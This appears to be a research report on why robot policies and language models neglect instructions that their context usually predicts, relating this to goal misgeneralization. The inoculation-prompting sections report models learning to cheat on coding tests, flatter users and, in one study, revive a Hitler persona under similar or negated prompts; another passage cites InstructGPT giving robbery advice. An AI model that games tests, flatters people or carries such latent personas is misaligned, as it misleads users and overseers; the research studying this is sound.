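The barrier alone helped little, and with new containers the result was much worse. This suggests that damage to the vision-language model wasn't the main problem. The first stage helped in every column, with or without the barrier.

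Yet the 88% in the first row is hard to reconcile with a randomly initialized action network learning to ignore language. A robot that ignored its instructions would choose the right one of four objects only a quarter of the time, so the single-stage policy must have been using them, at least for familiar objects. The first stage most improved performance with new objects and containers, and some of that gain may have come from extra practice at moving the arm. The experiment shows that the order of training matters for generalization, but it is weaker evidence about why some policies ignore instructions altogether.

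#### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues changed the objective in LangForce. Alongside the usual loss on actions, they introduced a term meant to increase

ln π(a|s,g) − ln p(a|s) = ln p(g|a,s) − ln p(g|s)

The left side is large when an action is much more likely with the instruction than without it. The right side measures the same quantity by how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action.

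The model estimates these probabilities by processing each demonstration twice. In both passes, 64 special tokens collect the information that the action generator needs. In one pass, these tokens come before the instruction, so they can use information only from the image. In the other, they come after the instruction, so they can use information from both the image and the instruction.

On SimplerEnv, the ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of trials. Adding the special tokens alone raised this to 57.5%, and the full method reached 66.5% (63.5% in one passage of the paper). Most of the gain therefore came from the second pass and the new objective. But SimplerEnv doesn't test instructions that conflict with what the scene suggests, so a higher success rate there doesn't necessarily mean the model follows instructions better.

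The LIBERO-PRO results in *APT* are more direct. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, LangForce succeeded in 10% to 48% of trials, depending on the suite, while π0.5 never exceeded 1%. But when the instruction stayed the same and the objects changed places, LangForce did worse than π0.5, scoring 11%, 10% and 4% on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, against 20%, 17% and 38%. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relied too much on language and too little on visual input. The two models also differ in their architecture and earlier training, so the new objective may not account for all of the differences in their results.

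It isn't clear why the objective works. Under exact coupling, the image already determines the instruction, so the action can't make the instruction any easier to guess. Both sides of the equation are then zero on every training example, whether or not the policy reads the goal, so the new term in its ideal form can't favor either kind of policy.

Unlike the ideal version, the practical version gets its gradient only from predicting the instruction's words in the pass where the special tokens have access to the image alone. In effect, this trains the model to name the task from the image, which doesn't in itself reward following the instruction. It might still help by preserving the model's language ability. Lian and colleagues report that the ordinary model could no longer hold a coherent conversation after robot training, while theirs still could when given text alone.

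### Is a bias a failure?

A defender of the original claim can accept all of these results. An optimizer is meant to lower the loss it is given, and consistently favoring one of several equally good solutions isn't a failure to do that. If two routes are equally short and a navigation program always chooses the one along the highway, it has still found a shortest route.

For exact coupling, this reply is right, because no solution has a lower loss. Branches work by changing which of the equal-loss solutions training reaches. Other changes to the training method may do the same, such as a different training order or a different objective (e.g. regret). But the reply doesn't show that neglect is inevitable, because designers choose the training method along with its biases. A method that reliably reaches the wrong equal-loss solution is a poor choice even if it minimizes the loss perfectly.

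Memorized exceptions are harder for the defender to explain. The classifier of Puli and colleagues did minimize the loss on its 1,000 training examples, so the optimizer succeeded in that sense. But the argument that ignoring the goal is optimal concerns the expected loss over the whole training distribution. The classifier failed by that standard, since it was wrong on about 16% of new examples even though a perfect predictor was available. The defender can't use the expected loss to argue that neglect is optimal and then switch to the training-set loss to argue that the optimizer did its job.

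### Same training, different demonstrations

The opposite kind of experiment keeps the training method and changes the data. If the policy then starts to follow its instructions, the method could already teach it to do so, but the original data didn't require it.

*ReSteer* (Chen and colleagues) first tested how well robots respond when a user changes the instruction partway through a task. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task after about 40% of these switches, the VLA MolmoAct after 30%, and OpenVLA-OFT after 25%. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time when the instruction did not change.

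At the start of a LIBERO-Goal task, only the instruction shows the goal. Once the arm is reaching for the drawer, the image shows the goal too, and in training the instruction always matches the task under way. So it makes sense that the policies would follow an instruction given at the start but often disregard a new one given later. They might also fail to follow the new one because no demonstration shows how to get from the middle of one task to the end of another.

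Chen and colleagues filled this gap with new training data. Their software takes a state from the middle of one task and finds a similar stage in a demonstration of another, for example a moment when the gripper is also empty and approaching an object. It connects the two with a short, straight movement and then continues with the second task. The training set now contains the same state with two instructions and a different action for each, so a policy that ignores the instruction can no longer fit both.

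One experiment collected new data mainly in states where changing the instruction had little effect on the policy's actions, as measured by I(A;G|S). This improved the policy more consistently than collecting the same amount of data in randomly chosen states. The result is evidence about the cause of the neglect, because the data helped most where the policy had responded least to language.

Fine-tuning π0.5 on the new data improved its score by 8.8%. The full method, which also trained the policy on its own successful switches, improved it by 11%. Roughly half of the switches still failed, whether these gains are relative or in percentage points.

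The effect was larger on a real robot in a toy kitchen, where π0.5 was fine-tuned with the new data but without the additional self-training. It succeeded in 7% of switches before any fine-tuning, 33% after fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, and 73% when the new data was included. The paper's results for five individual switches average 40% and 84% for the two fine-tuned versions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement is about the same. Success on single tasks hardly changed, so the robot had learned its tasks well enough from the ordinary demonstrations, but not how to switch between them.

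This is good evidence that plain imitation can produce a policy that follows instructions when they help predict the actions in the data. It doesn't show that missing contrasts between instructions were the only cause of the original neglect, because the new data also demonstrate new movements. In one comparison, the researchers added only the first part of each connecting movement, labeled with the new instruction. The policy responded to switches better than before, but not as well as with complete movements. Both the contrast between instructions and the additional demonstrations of movement seem to have contributed.

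New data can also teach a policy to disregard its goal. Wang and colleagues wanted a car that wouldn't follow a command to turn where there is no road. They copied examples of driving along an ordinary stretch of road and relabeled them with commands to turn or go straight, but left the recorded lane-keeping unchanged. They also gave the network a separate variable for the command it would carry out. When 10% of the commands in a test were wrong, this car completed 83% of its trips in the training town. The networks that followed commands more closely completed at most 19%, and several followed wrong commands off the road.

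## Instructions overridden by familiar contexts in language models

A language model receives its goal in the same text as the rest of its input. If a user writes "choose an incorrect option" above an exam question, that instruction is the goal input and the question is the state. The two are harder to separate in a puzzle, because the words that matter may be a condition, such as that the rabbits are infertile. As with the robots, if a text has nearly always come with one instruction or condition, the model may not respond to a different one.

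Models fail to follow instructions for many reasons, so a failure should count as a case of this problem only if it meets three requirements:

1. In training, the rest of the text predicted the instruction. Otherwise, ignoring the instruction would have raised the loss.
2. When the two conflict, the model does what the context usually calls for. Other wrong answers may only show that the task was hard.
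3. The model understands the instruction and could carry it out.

Developers rarely publish the data that their largest models learn from, so evidence on predictability is mostly indirect.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one, the rabbits of the Fibonacci puzzle, which normally breed every month, are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. In another, a garage with infinitely many spaces is only partly full, so a new car can take an empty one. (In the familiar version it is full, and every car has to move.)

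The set contains 80 puzzles based on ten classic ideas and 84 competition math problems. A language model proposed 1,100 altered math problems, and a stronger model and a human checker rejected all but 84.

Jang and colleagues compared models that answer fairly directly with versions that first write a long chain of reasoning. They also used another model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered condition. The last two columns below include only the responses judged to reflect it.

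| Model (direct / reasoning) | Puzzles solved, direct | Puzzles solved, reasoning | Solved if condition reflected, direct | Solved if condition reflected, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 70% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54% | 51% | 66% | 52% |
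| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% | 41% | 39% |

Reasoning lowered performance sharply in some models and hardly at all in others. Misreading the altered condition doesn't explain the largest drops, since Qwen3-32B's responses reflected that condition more often with reasoning (96%) than without it (84%).

Jang and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit on how often a model went back to the familiar problem, which they don't count directly. With reasoning, about 59% of Qwen3-32B's responses reflected the new condition but still reached a wrong answer, compared with about 22% without reasoning. Some of these must be ordinary mistakes. The judge was also lenient, passing a response if any part of it resembled a step of the correct solution.

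A second measure compares each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. When a reasoning model got the answer wrong, its later paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution. So these models often began by working on the altered problem, then gradually shifted toward the familiar original.

The math results show a similarly large drop, but they are weaker evidence than the puzzles, which have simpler answers. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original problems from AIME, an American math competition, but only 30% of the altered ones. Of the six altered math problems printed as samples, two have wrong answer keys and a third requires finding a minimum that doesn't exist. One key includes x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is zero at that value. A model that reasoned carefully enough to reject this solution would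 be marked wrong, so the errors may lower the scores of reasoning models in particular.

### When the change looks like a typing error

Some responses treated the change as a user error. In one prompt, the user stated explicitly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but the model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Such a guess can be rational, just as it can be rational for the kitchen robot to follow the scene when wrong instructions are more common than unusual requests. Someone who types a famous puzzle with one number changed may well have misremembered it. But the guess is rational only if a mistake could plausibly have produced the text. People often drop a word or mistype a number, but they rarely add, by mistake, a sentence saying that the puzzle is not the famous one.

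Jang and colleagues tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%. On altered problems from MATH500, another set of competition problems, it rose from 31% to between 32% and 41%. Suspicion of typing errors may therefore explain some of the failures, but most remained.

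### Altered riddles and reversed questions in 2026

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning off. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

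The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants showed the reverse pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick, as there usually is in a riddle. The human participants mostly gave the plain answer, even though they read the same question, "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining.

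This experiment also provides some evidence that the context predicted the condition. Given the first 40% of each riddle, the models completed up to 43% of them almost word for word, so the opening was often enough to predict the details that the altered version changes. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

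Memorization might be the mechanism behind a model's neglect of a riddle's conditions, although it is usually offered as a rival explanation. A model that goes from a riddle's opening to a stored answer is ignoring the rest of the riddle. This narrows the claim, because such a model might read conditions well in texts it hasn't memorized.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is rational because nearly everything that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check what the problem requires. The rest of the text also weakens the objection. A riddle's form makes a trick likely, but the model can read that a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

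Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other eight models. It answered 91% of all the riddles correctly and usually gave a plain answer when no trick was needed. Each of the others answered more than a third of the altered riddles as if they involved a trick.

Results from *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also suggest progress. Tang asked eight models 100 questions with an obvious but wrong answer, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.3%. Extended reasoning raised the scores of the two newer models by about three points, whereas Jang and colleagues found large losses in some reasoning models. However, most of these questions set a habit against common sense rather than against an explicit instruction.

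Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ran a more direct test in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 family the same multiple-choice questions with two different instructions, much as other researchers gave robots a new instruction in an unchanged scene. One instruction asked for the correct option, and the other asked for an incorrect one. For the questions that a model answered correctly under the first instruction, they measured how often it gave the same correct answer under the second.

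| Questions | Smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) | Largest model (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| School science, ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| School science, OpenBookQA | 70.6% | 1.4% |

Random choice would give the correct answer a quarter of the time, so the smallest model was doing the usual task rather than just getting confused. But knowing the right answer doesn't prove that it understood the reversed instruction, so it may not meet the third requirement.

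The largest model almost always complied. The models in this family share a training recipe, and in nearly all the text they learned from, exam questions presumably come with a request for the right answer. So a strong link between a context and its usual instruction doesn't by itself make a model ignore a different one. Larger models don't always comply more often, either. On one of three datasets, the largest model ignored an instruction to double the answer to an arithmetic problem more often than a model a third of its size did.

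### Fine-tuning under one constant instruction

In the extreme case, every fine-tuning example has the same instruction. The instruction then provides no information, so a model can ignore it without doing worse in training, whatever the rest of the text contains. How the model responds to any other instruction depends on what it learned before fine-tuning and how much of that it retains.

A language model fine-tuned on one task can keep giving that task's answers when a prompt asks for something else. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, trained mT5, a model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to answer "True" or "False". They also tested it on other tasks, with a worked example of the task in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions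 were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of its responses to requests to translate English into German.

Models that can already follow instructions show similar damage. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three such models after fine-tuning on factual questions with answers of about 30 tokens, roughly a tenth the length of the models' usual answers. It reports that one of them, SmolLM3, wrote only a single sentence when asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lowercase, and broke the lowercase rule too. Varying the instructions doesn't always prevent this. *ISA-Bench* (2025) found that an audio-language model fine-tuned on varied wordings could lose earlier abilities and repeat only a few responses like those in its training data.

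A model that ignores its instructions can appear more robust to changes in their wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned models under one fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their performance varied across paraphrases of the instruction. For models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the variation fell by 54% to 71%. Either greater robustness or ignoring the instruction could explain this drop, because every paraphrase described the same task. Testing the models with an instruction that asks for the opposite labels would separate the two explanations.

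With 8 billion parameters, the variation didn't change reliably. But it depended on which of two instructions Choi had used throughout training, even though both described the same task. The instruction's wording therefore affected what the model learned, although the instruction carried no information within a training run because it never changed.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which two papers introduced in October 2025, uses this effect deliberately. When training examples teach an unwanted habit along with something useful, the trainer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show that habit. After training, the trainer removes the instruction, and the model shows the habit less often than if it had been trained without the instruction.

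In the simplest experiment, from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did both everywhere. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

A model that always speaks Spanish would have had the same training loss as one that speaks Spanish only when told to, but fine-tuning produced something closer to the second model. This would be less surprising if the instruction had varied, as it did in another experiment by Tan and colleagues. They mixed Spanish and French answers and added the instruction only to the Spanish ones. In that case the instruction helps predict the language, so using it lowers the training loss.

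Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Log loss shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. The instruction then reduces the loss from 6.9 nats to 0.01, and the push toward Spanish, which is one minus the probability, from almost 1 to 0.01. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns them.

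On this account, when following and ignoring the instruction work equally well in training, the model's existing ability to follow it determines which the model learns, as seems to have happened with OpenVLA and the colored squares.

Two further tests support the explanation:

- An irrelevant constant prompt didn't work. When Tan and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws, prompts that mentioned flawed code or malice reduced the broader bad behavior that such training can cause. A meaningless string didn't, and neither did a similar prompt that left out the flaws.
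- A prompt could acquire the necessary meaning shortly beforehand. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", and this sentence then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A matching association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning to cheat on coding tests, flatter users, give toxic replies and rely on a misleading cue. They also found that instructions that more strongly produced a habit before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This pattern doesn't easily explain why some prompts greatly reduced the cheating Qwen 2 learned on coding tests, since none of the prompts made the model cheat before training. The prompts may have made cheating more probable but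 still too rare to appear in the samples.

Wichers and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the protection weakens with longer training. This makes sense if the constant instruction works because of what the model learned earlier, since nothing in the new data rewards the model for continuing to use the instruction.

The method also helps explain the failure of mT5. Wang and colleagues largely prevented this failure by training in two stages. They first froze the model and trained a short sequence of numerical vectors, placed before the input, until the model produced the "True" or "False" format. They then trained the model with these vectors in place, and removed them for other tasks. Like an inoculation prompt, the vectors already elicited the format, so the model itself had to change less.

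#### Behavior that returns under the wrong instruction

An inoculated model depends on its instruction but doesn't necessarily follow it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the model its name, using a format that had accompanied those answers in training.

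Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so without the inoculation instruction, but almost always did when it was restored. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The similar wording seems to have brought the persona back, even though the meaning of this instruction should have made the models less likely to adopt it.

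Later work has found similar results. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recover more of the suppressed behavior when they produce internal states closer to those produced by the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the unwanted behavior and found that the prompt containing that word often triggered the behavior even when negated.

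The leakage can be smaller when the model itself writes the training answers under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately false trivia answers. Under the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 22% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and about 12% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them. They found no harmful or hostile answers under a prompt with the opposite meaning. But a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement.

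## Whether neglecting the goal input is goal misgeneralization

A robot that picks up the usual object when someone asks for a different one is doing something sensible, but not what was requested. The same is true of a language model that solves a famous puzzle instead of the altered version in its prompt. These failures resemble goal misgeneralization, but the standard examples of that are game-playing agents that had no goal input to neglect.

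### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for agents that learn from rewards. An agent trains on a reward R, the intended objective, and then enters a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably there but earns little reward under R because it appears to optimize a different reward, R′. If it gets stuck or acts at random instead, that is a capability failure.

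To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

The first explanation treats the path as the behavior of an agent pursuing some reward R, and averages over the rewards the agent might be pursuing. The second treats the path as the output of a "device", a rule for choosing actions that has no goal, and averages over possible rules. The weights η are prior probabilities. A policy meets the formal definition if it gets low reward in the new environment and the agent explanation fits its paths better, on average, than the device explanation does.

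Langosco and colleagues tried this comparison on a small grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the square where the goal had been in training, and 0.07 when it had memorized one route and moved at random from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for video games they proposed a plausible R′ and checked whether the agent's behavior fitted it.

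They also list two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it may only memorize sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy, a reward that correlates with the intended one in training but stops correlating with it later. They expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias, because both conditions are common. That bias may favor a proxy that is simpler or that gives reward more often.

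#### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates.

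In a maze game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on the location when training placed the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

In a second maze, the goal had no fixed location for the agent to learn. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This counts as misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to follow shape rather than color, but the training levels were consistent with either goal.

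In Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

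Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further.

### How a coin differs from an instruction

None of these agents received a goal as an input. Their designers wanted the same thing in every level, and the CoinRun agent ignored part of the state.

The mathematics is nearly the same, though. If we treat the coin's position as the goal g and the rest of the level as the state s, then the right-hand end is h(s), and a level with the coin anywhere else is a conflict case. The 2% of levels with randomly placed coins correspond to a small δ in the kitchen. Conversely, we can count the kitchen robot's instruction as part of its state. The intended reward is then R(s,a,s′,g), while the goal-blind robot acts as if its reward were R(s,a,s′,h(s)). The two agree throughout training,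 which makes R(s,a,s′,h(s)) the kind of proxy that the second condition describes.

The CoinRun agent was meant to have one goal, and the coin only showed where to pursue it, whereas the kitchen robot was meant to take its goal from a user. If the robot ignores the instruction, it has failed to accept the user's choice more than it has swapped one goal for another.

#### Whether the system could have done what was wanted

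Shah and colleagues' definition requires the CoinRun agent to have been capable of the intended task in the new levels, and it isn't obvious that it was. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and studied when it should ask a more reliable agent for help. They trained two helper policies to decide when to ask, one that saw the screen and one that saw only the agent's internal features.

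The helper that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that saw the internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

If they are right, the agent had the skills to reach a coin in the middle of a level but could not aim for one. It meets the capability requirement if having the component skills is enough, but not if the agent must be able to do the whole task without further learning. The evidence is indirect, however. Ledges were a good enough cue that the second helper may have gained little from using information about the coin, even if the features contained some.

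The case for calling robot policies capable is stronger. When Jiang and colleagues named a different object in a familiar scene, a simple classifier could identify the newly named object from the policies' internal representations with high accuracy, even though the arm usually went to the old one. In the simulated scenes, every object they named had also appeared in the training set. The policies encoded the instruction, but it had little effect on their actions compared with the image. So a policy can neglect its goal either because it never represents the goal or because it represents the goal but doesn't act on it, and a definition based on behavior doesn't distinguish between the two.

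### Goals stated in words

Shah and colleagues give an example in which the prompt states the task. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, had to evaluate arithmetic expressions, asking the user for the value of any unknown variable. The worked examples in the prompt all contained unknowns. When an expression had none, Gopher asked a redundant question anyway. According to a companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the test's designers had guessed that a model might come to treat gathering information as valuable in itself. In this report's terms, the examples made asking a question the default, and Gopher followed that default instead of the stated task.

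*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also put the goal in the prompt. Its agent had to collect a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. In another version, a goal-like object served no purpose but still systematically influenced the agent's behavior. The paper conjectures that training had linked keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always suppress this association. This is close to neglecting a goal input, although nobody measured how well such scenes predict the goal in the model's training data.

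Another possible remedy is to describe the task in natural language. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes work by Starace (2023), who gave goal-conditioned agents such descriptions to bias them toward the intended goal. A description can make the intended goal clearer, but it is itself a goal input. If the scene predicts the description throughout training, an agent can ignore it without losing reward, so the method depends on the agent already being inclined to use language.

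#### Whether the specification was correct

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flaw in the designer's reward or instructions. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is correct.

In practice, this distinction can depend on feedback that people never gave. The companion post discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that would give advice on robbing a grocery store despite training meant to make it harmless. The people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have scored this advice highly. The post proposes asking whether they would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the failure is goal misgeneralization, and otherwise it is specification gaming.

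The same question arises for the kitchen robot under exact coupling, because no demonstration shows what to do when someone asks for the drawer in scene A. The answer depends on what the demonstrator would have done. If the demonstrator would have opened the drawer, the demonstrations were correct but incomplete, and fetching the cup is a candidate for goal misgeneralization. But if the demonstrator would have fetched the cup, assuming that the user misspoke, the robot has copied the demonstrator faithfully.

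### What a goal-blind policy does in a conflict case

Goal-blindness only determines that the policy will act on the scene. Whether its failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on how it acts.

The clearest case of goal misgeneralization is a policy that competently pursues h(s). Jiang and colleagues recorded whether a robot made a committed attempt to pick up an object and whether it completed the task. The table shows what four policies did in LIBERO-Object when the instruction named a different object from usual. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

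| Policy | Went for the usual object | Completed the usual task | Success rate with the usual instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.5% | 69.5% | 98.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.3% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 84.4% | 99.6% |

The policies completed the newly requested task in at most 11.5% of trials. GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM closely fit the description of goal misgeneralization because they skillfully did the wrong task nearly every time. On a real robot, GR00T N1.7 went for the usual object in 94.2% of trials and completed the usual task in 90.8%.

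π0.5 is a less pure example. It failed in about a fifth of its attempts at the usual object, compared with less than 2% of all trials under the usual instruction. A completely goal-blind policy would have done equally well under both instructions, so the new one did have an effect, but much of that effect was to make π0.5 clumsier at the wrong task.

If the new instruction had disrupted the robot so much that it dropped things or stopped moving, that would have been a capability failure. SmolVLA came closer to this in the camera-angle experiment, where it never went for the wrong bowl but seldom completed the right task. Many failures are hard to classify as either capability failures or goal misgeneralization. The companion post to Shah and colleagues' paper describes a test of whether a language model that summarized news articles would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained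 none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", and the example did not appear in the paper. Published examples of goal misgeneralization are therefore partly selected for being clear.

#### Choosing a goal at random

A goal-blind policy can also behave purposefully without favoring any particular goal. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks fit the scene equally well, and Chen and colleagues write that a policy without instructions "effectively commits to a random goal".

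The formal and informal versions of Langosco and colleagues' definition seem to give different results for this case. Under the formal version, we assess each path separately and average over possible goals, so a purposeful movement toward any object counts as goal-directed, and the policy meets the definition. The informal version requires a different reward that the policy appears to optimize, but none of the ten tasks explains its behavior across trials. We could attribute to it the goal of completing *any* of the ten tasks, but that would do little to help us predict what the robot will do next.

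This policy also did badly in training, because the scene didn't predict the goal. A policy that ignored a predictable goal might still start choosing at random if someone later moved it to a third room where a cup and a drawer were equally prominent. That room would have no usual goal, and the policy's behavior would depend on which small details resembled scene A or scene B.

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied something similar in a simple environment where designers could specify some goals explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers looked for subtle features of the environment that might determine the choice. If such features exist, the agent follows some version of h(s) that nobody has worked out yet, rather than choosing at random.

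Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to measure how orderly such choices are. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, and then gave each agent choices between pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. For each agent, they assigned every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

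σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So these agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that their training had never covered.

The preferences are harder to predict from first principles. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Both experiments used image-processing networks in mazes, so a designer can't assume that such networks will always prefer the same kind of feature.

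### When the wrong goal is good enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask when a training objective allows goal misgeneralization. They classify the situations an agent can face, which they call levels, by whether each one distinguishes the true goal from a proxy. They measure performance by return, which is the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy has a true-goal return more than an amount C below the best possible.

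Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in later use. Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

α ≤ ε

then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in later use, and its return there falls short of the best by more than βC.

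The proof considers a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In the kitchen, α is the share of conflict cases, δ. If the robot earns one point for the right task and 1% of the requests are unusual, the goal-blind policy averages 0.99 points. A training procedure that accepts anything above 0.98 would accept this policy.

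Under exact coupling, α is zero, so the result holds even for a perfect optimizer with ε = 0. This restates the earlier tie between the goal-reading and goal-blind policies in terms of reward. The theorem shows that the acceptable policies include one that pursues the wrong goal. It doesn't show that training will produce that policy, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the model.

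#### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Their remedy is to change the objective. The regret of a policy in a level is the gap between the best possible return there and the return that the policy gets:

G(π;θ) = max_π′ V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ)

where θ is the level and V is the expected return. Instead of maximizing the average return over a fixed mix of levels, the trainer looks for a policy whose regret is as small as possible when an adversary chooses the levels. If the kitchen robot ignores its instructions, the adversary will choose only conflict cases, and the robot's regret will be 1 however rare those cases were originally.

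Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the new mix of levels. A policy that can see which level it is in can, in principle, be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε under every mix. For the kitchen robot, seeing the level includes receiving the instruction.

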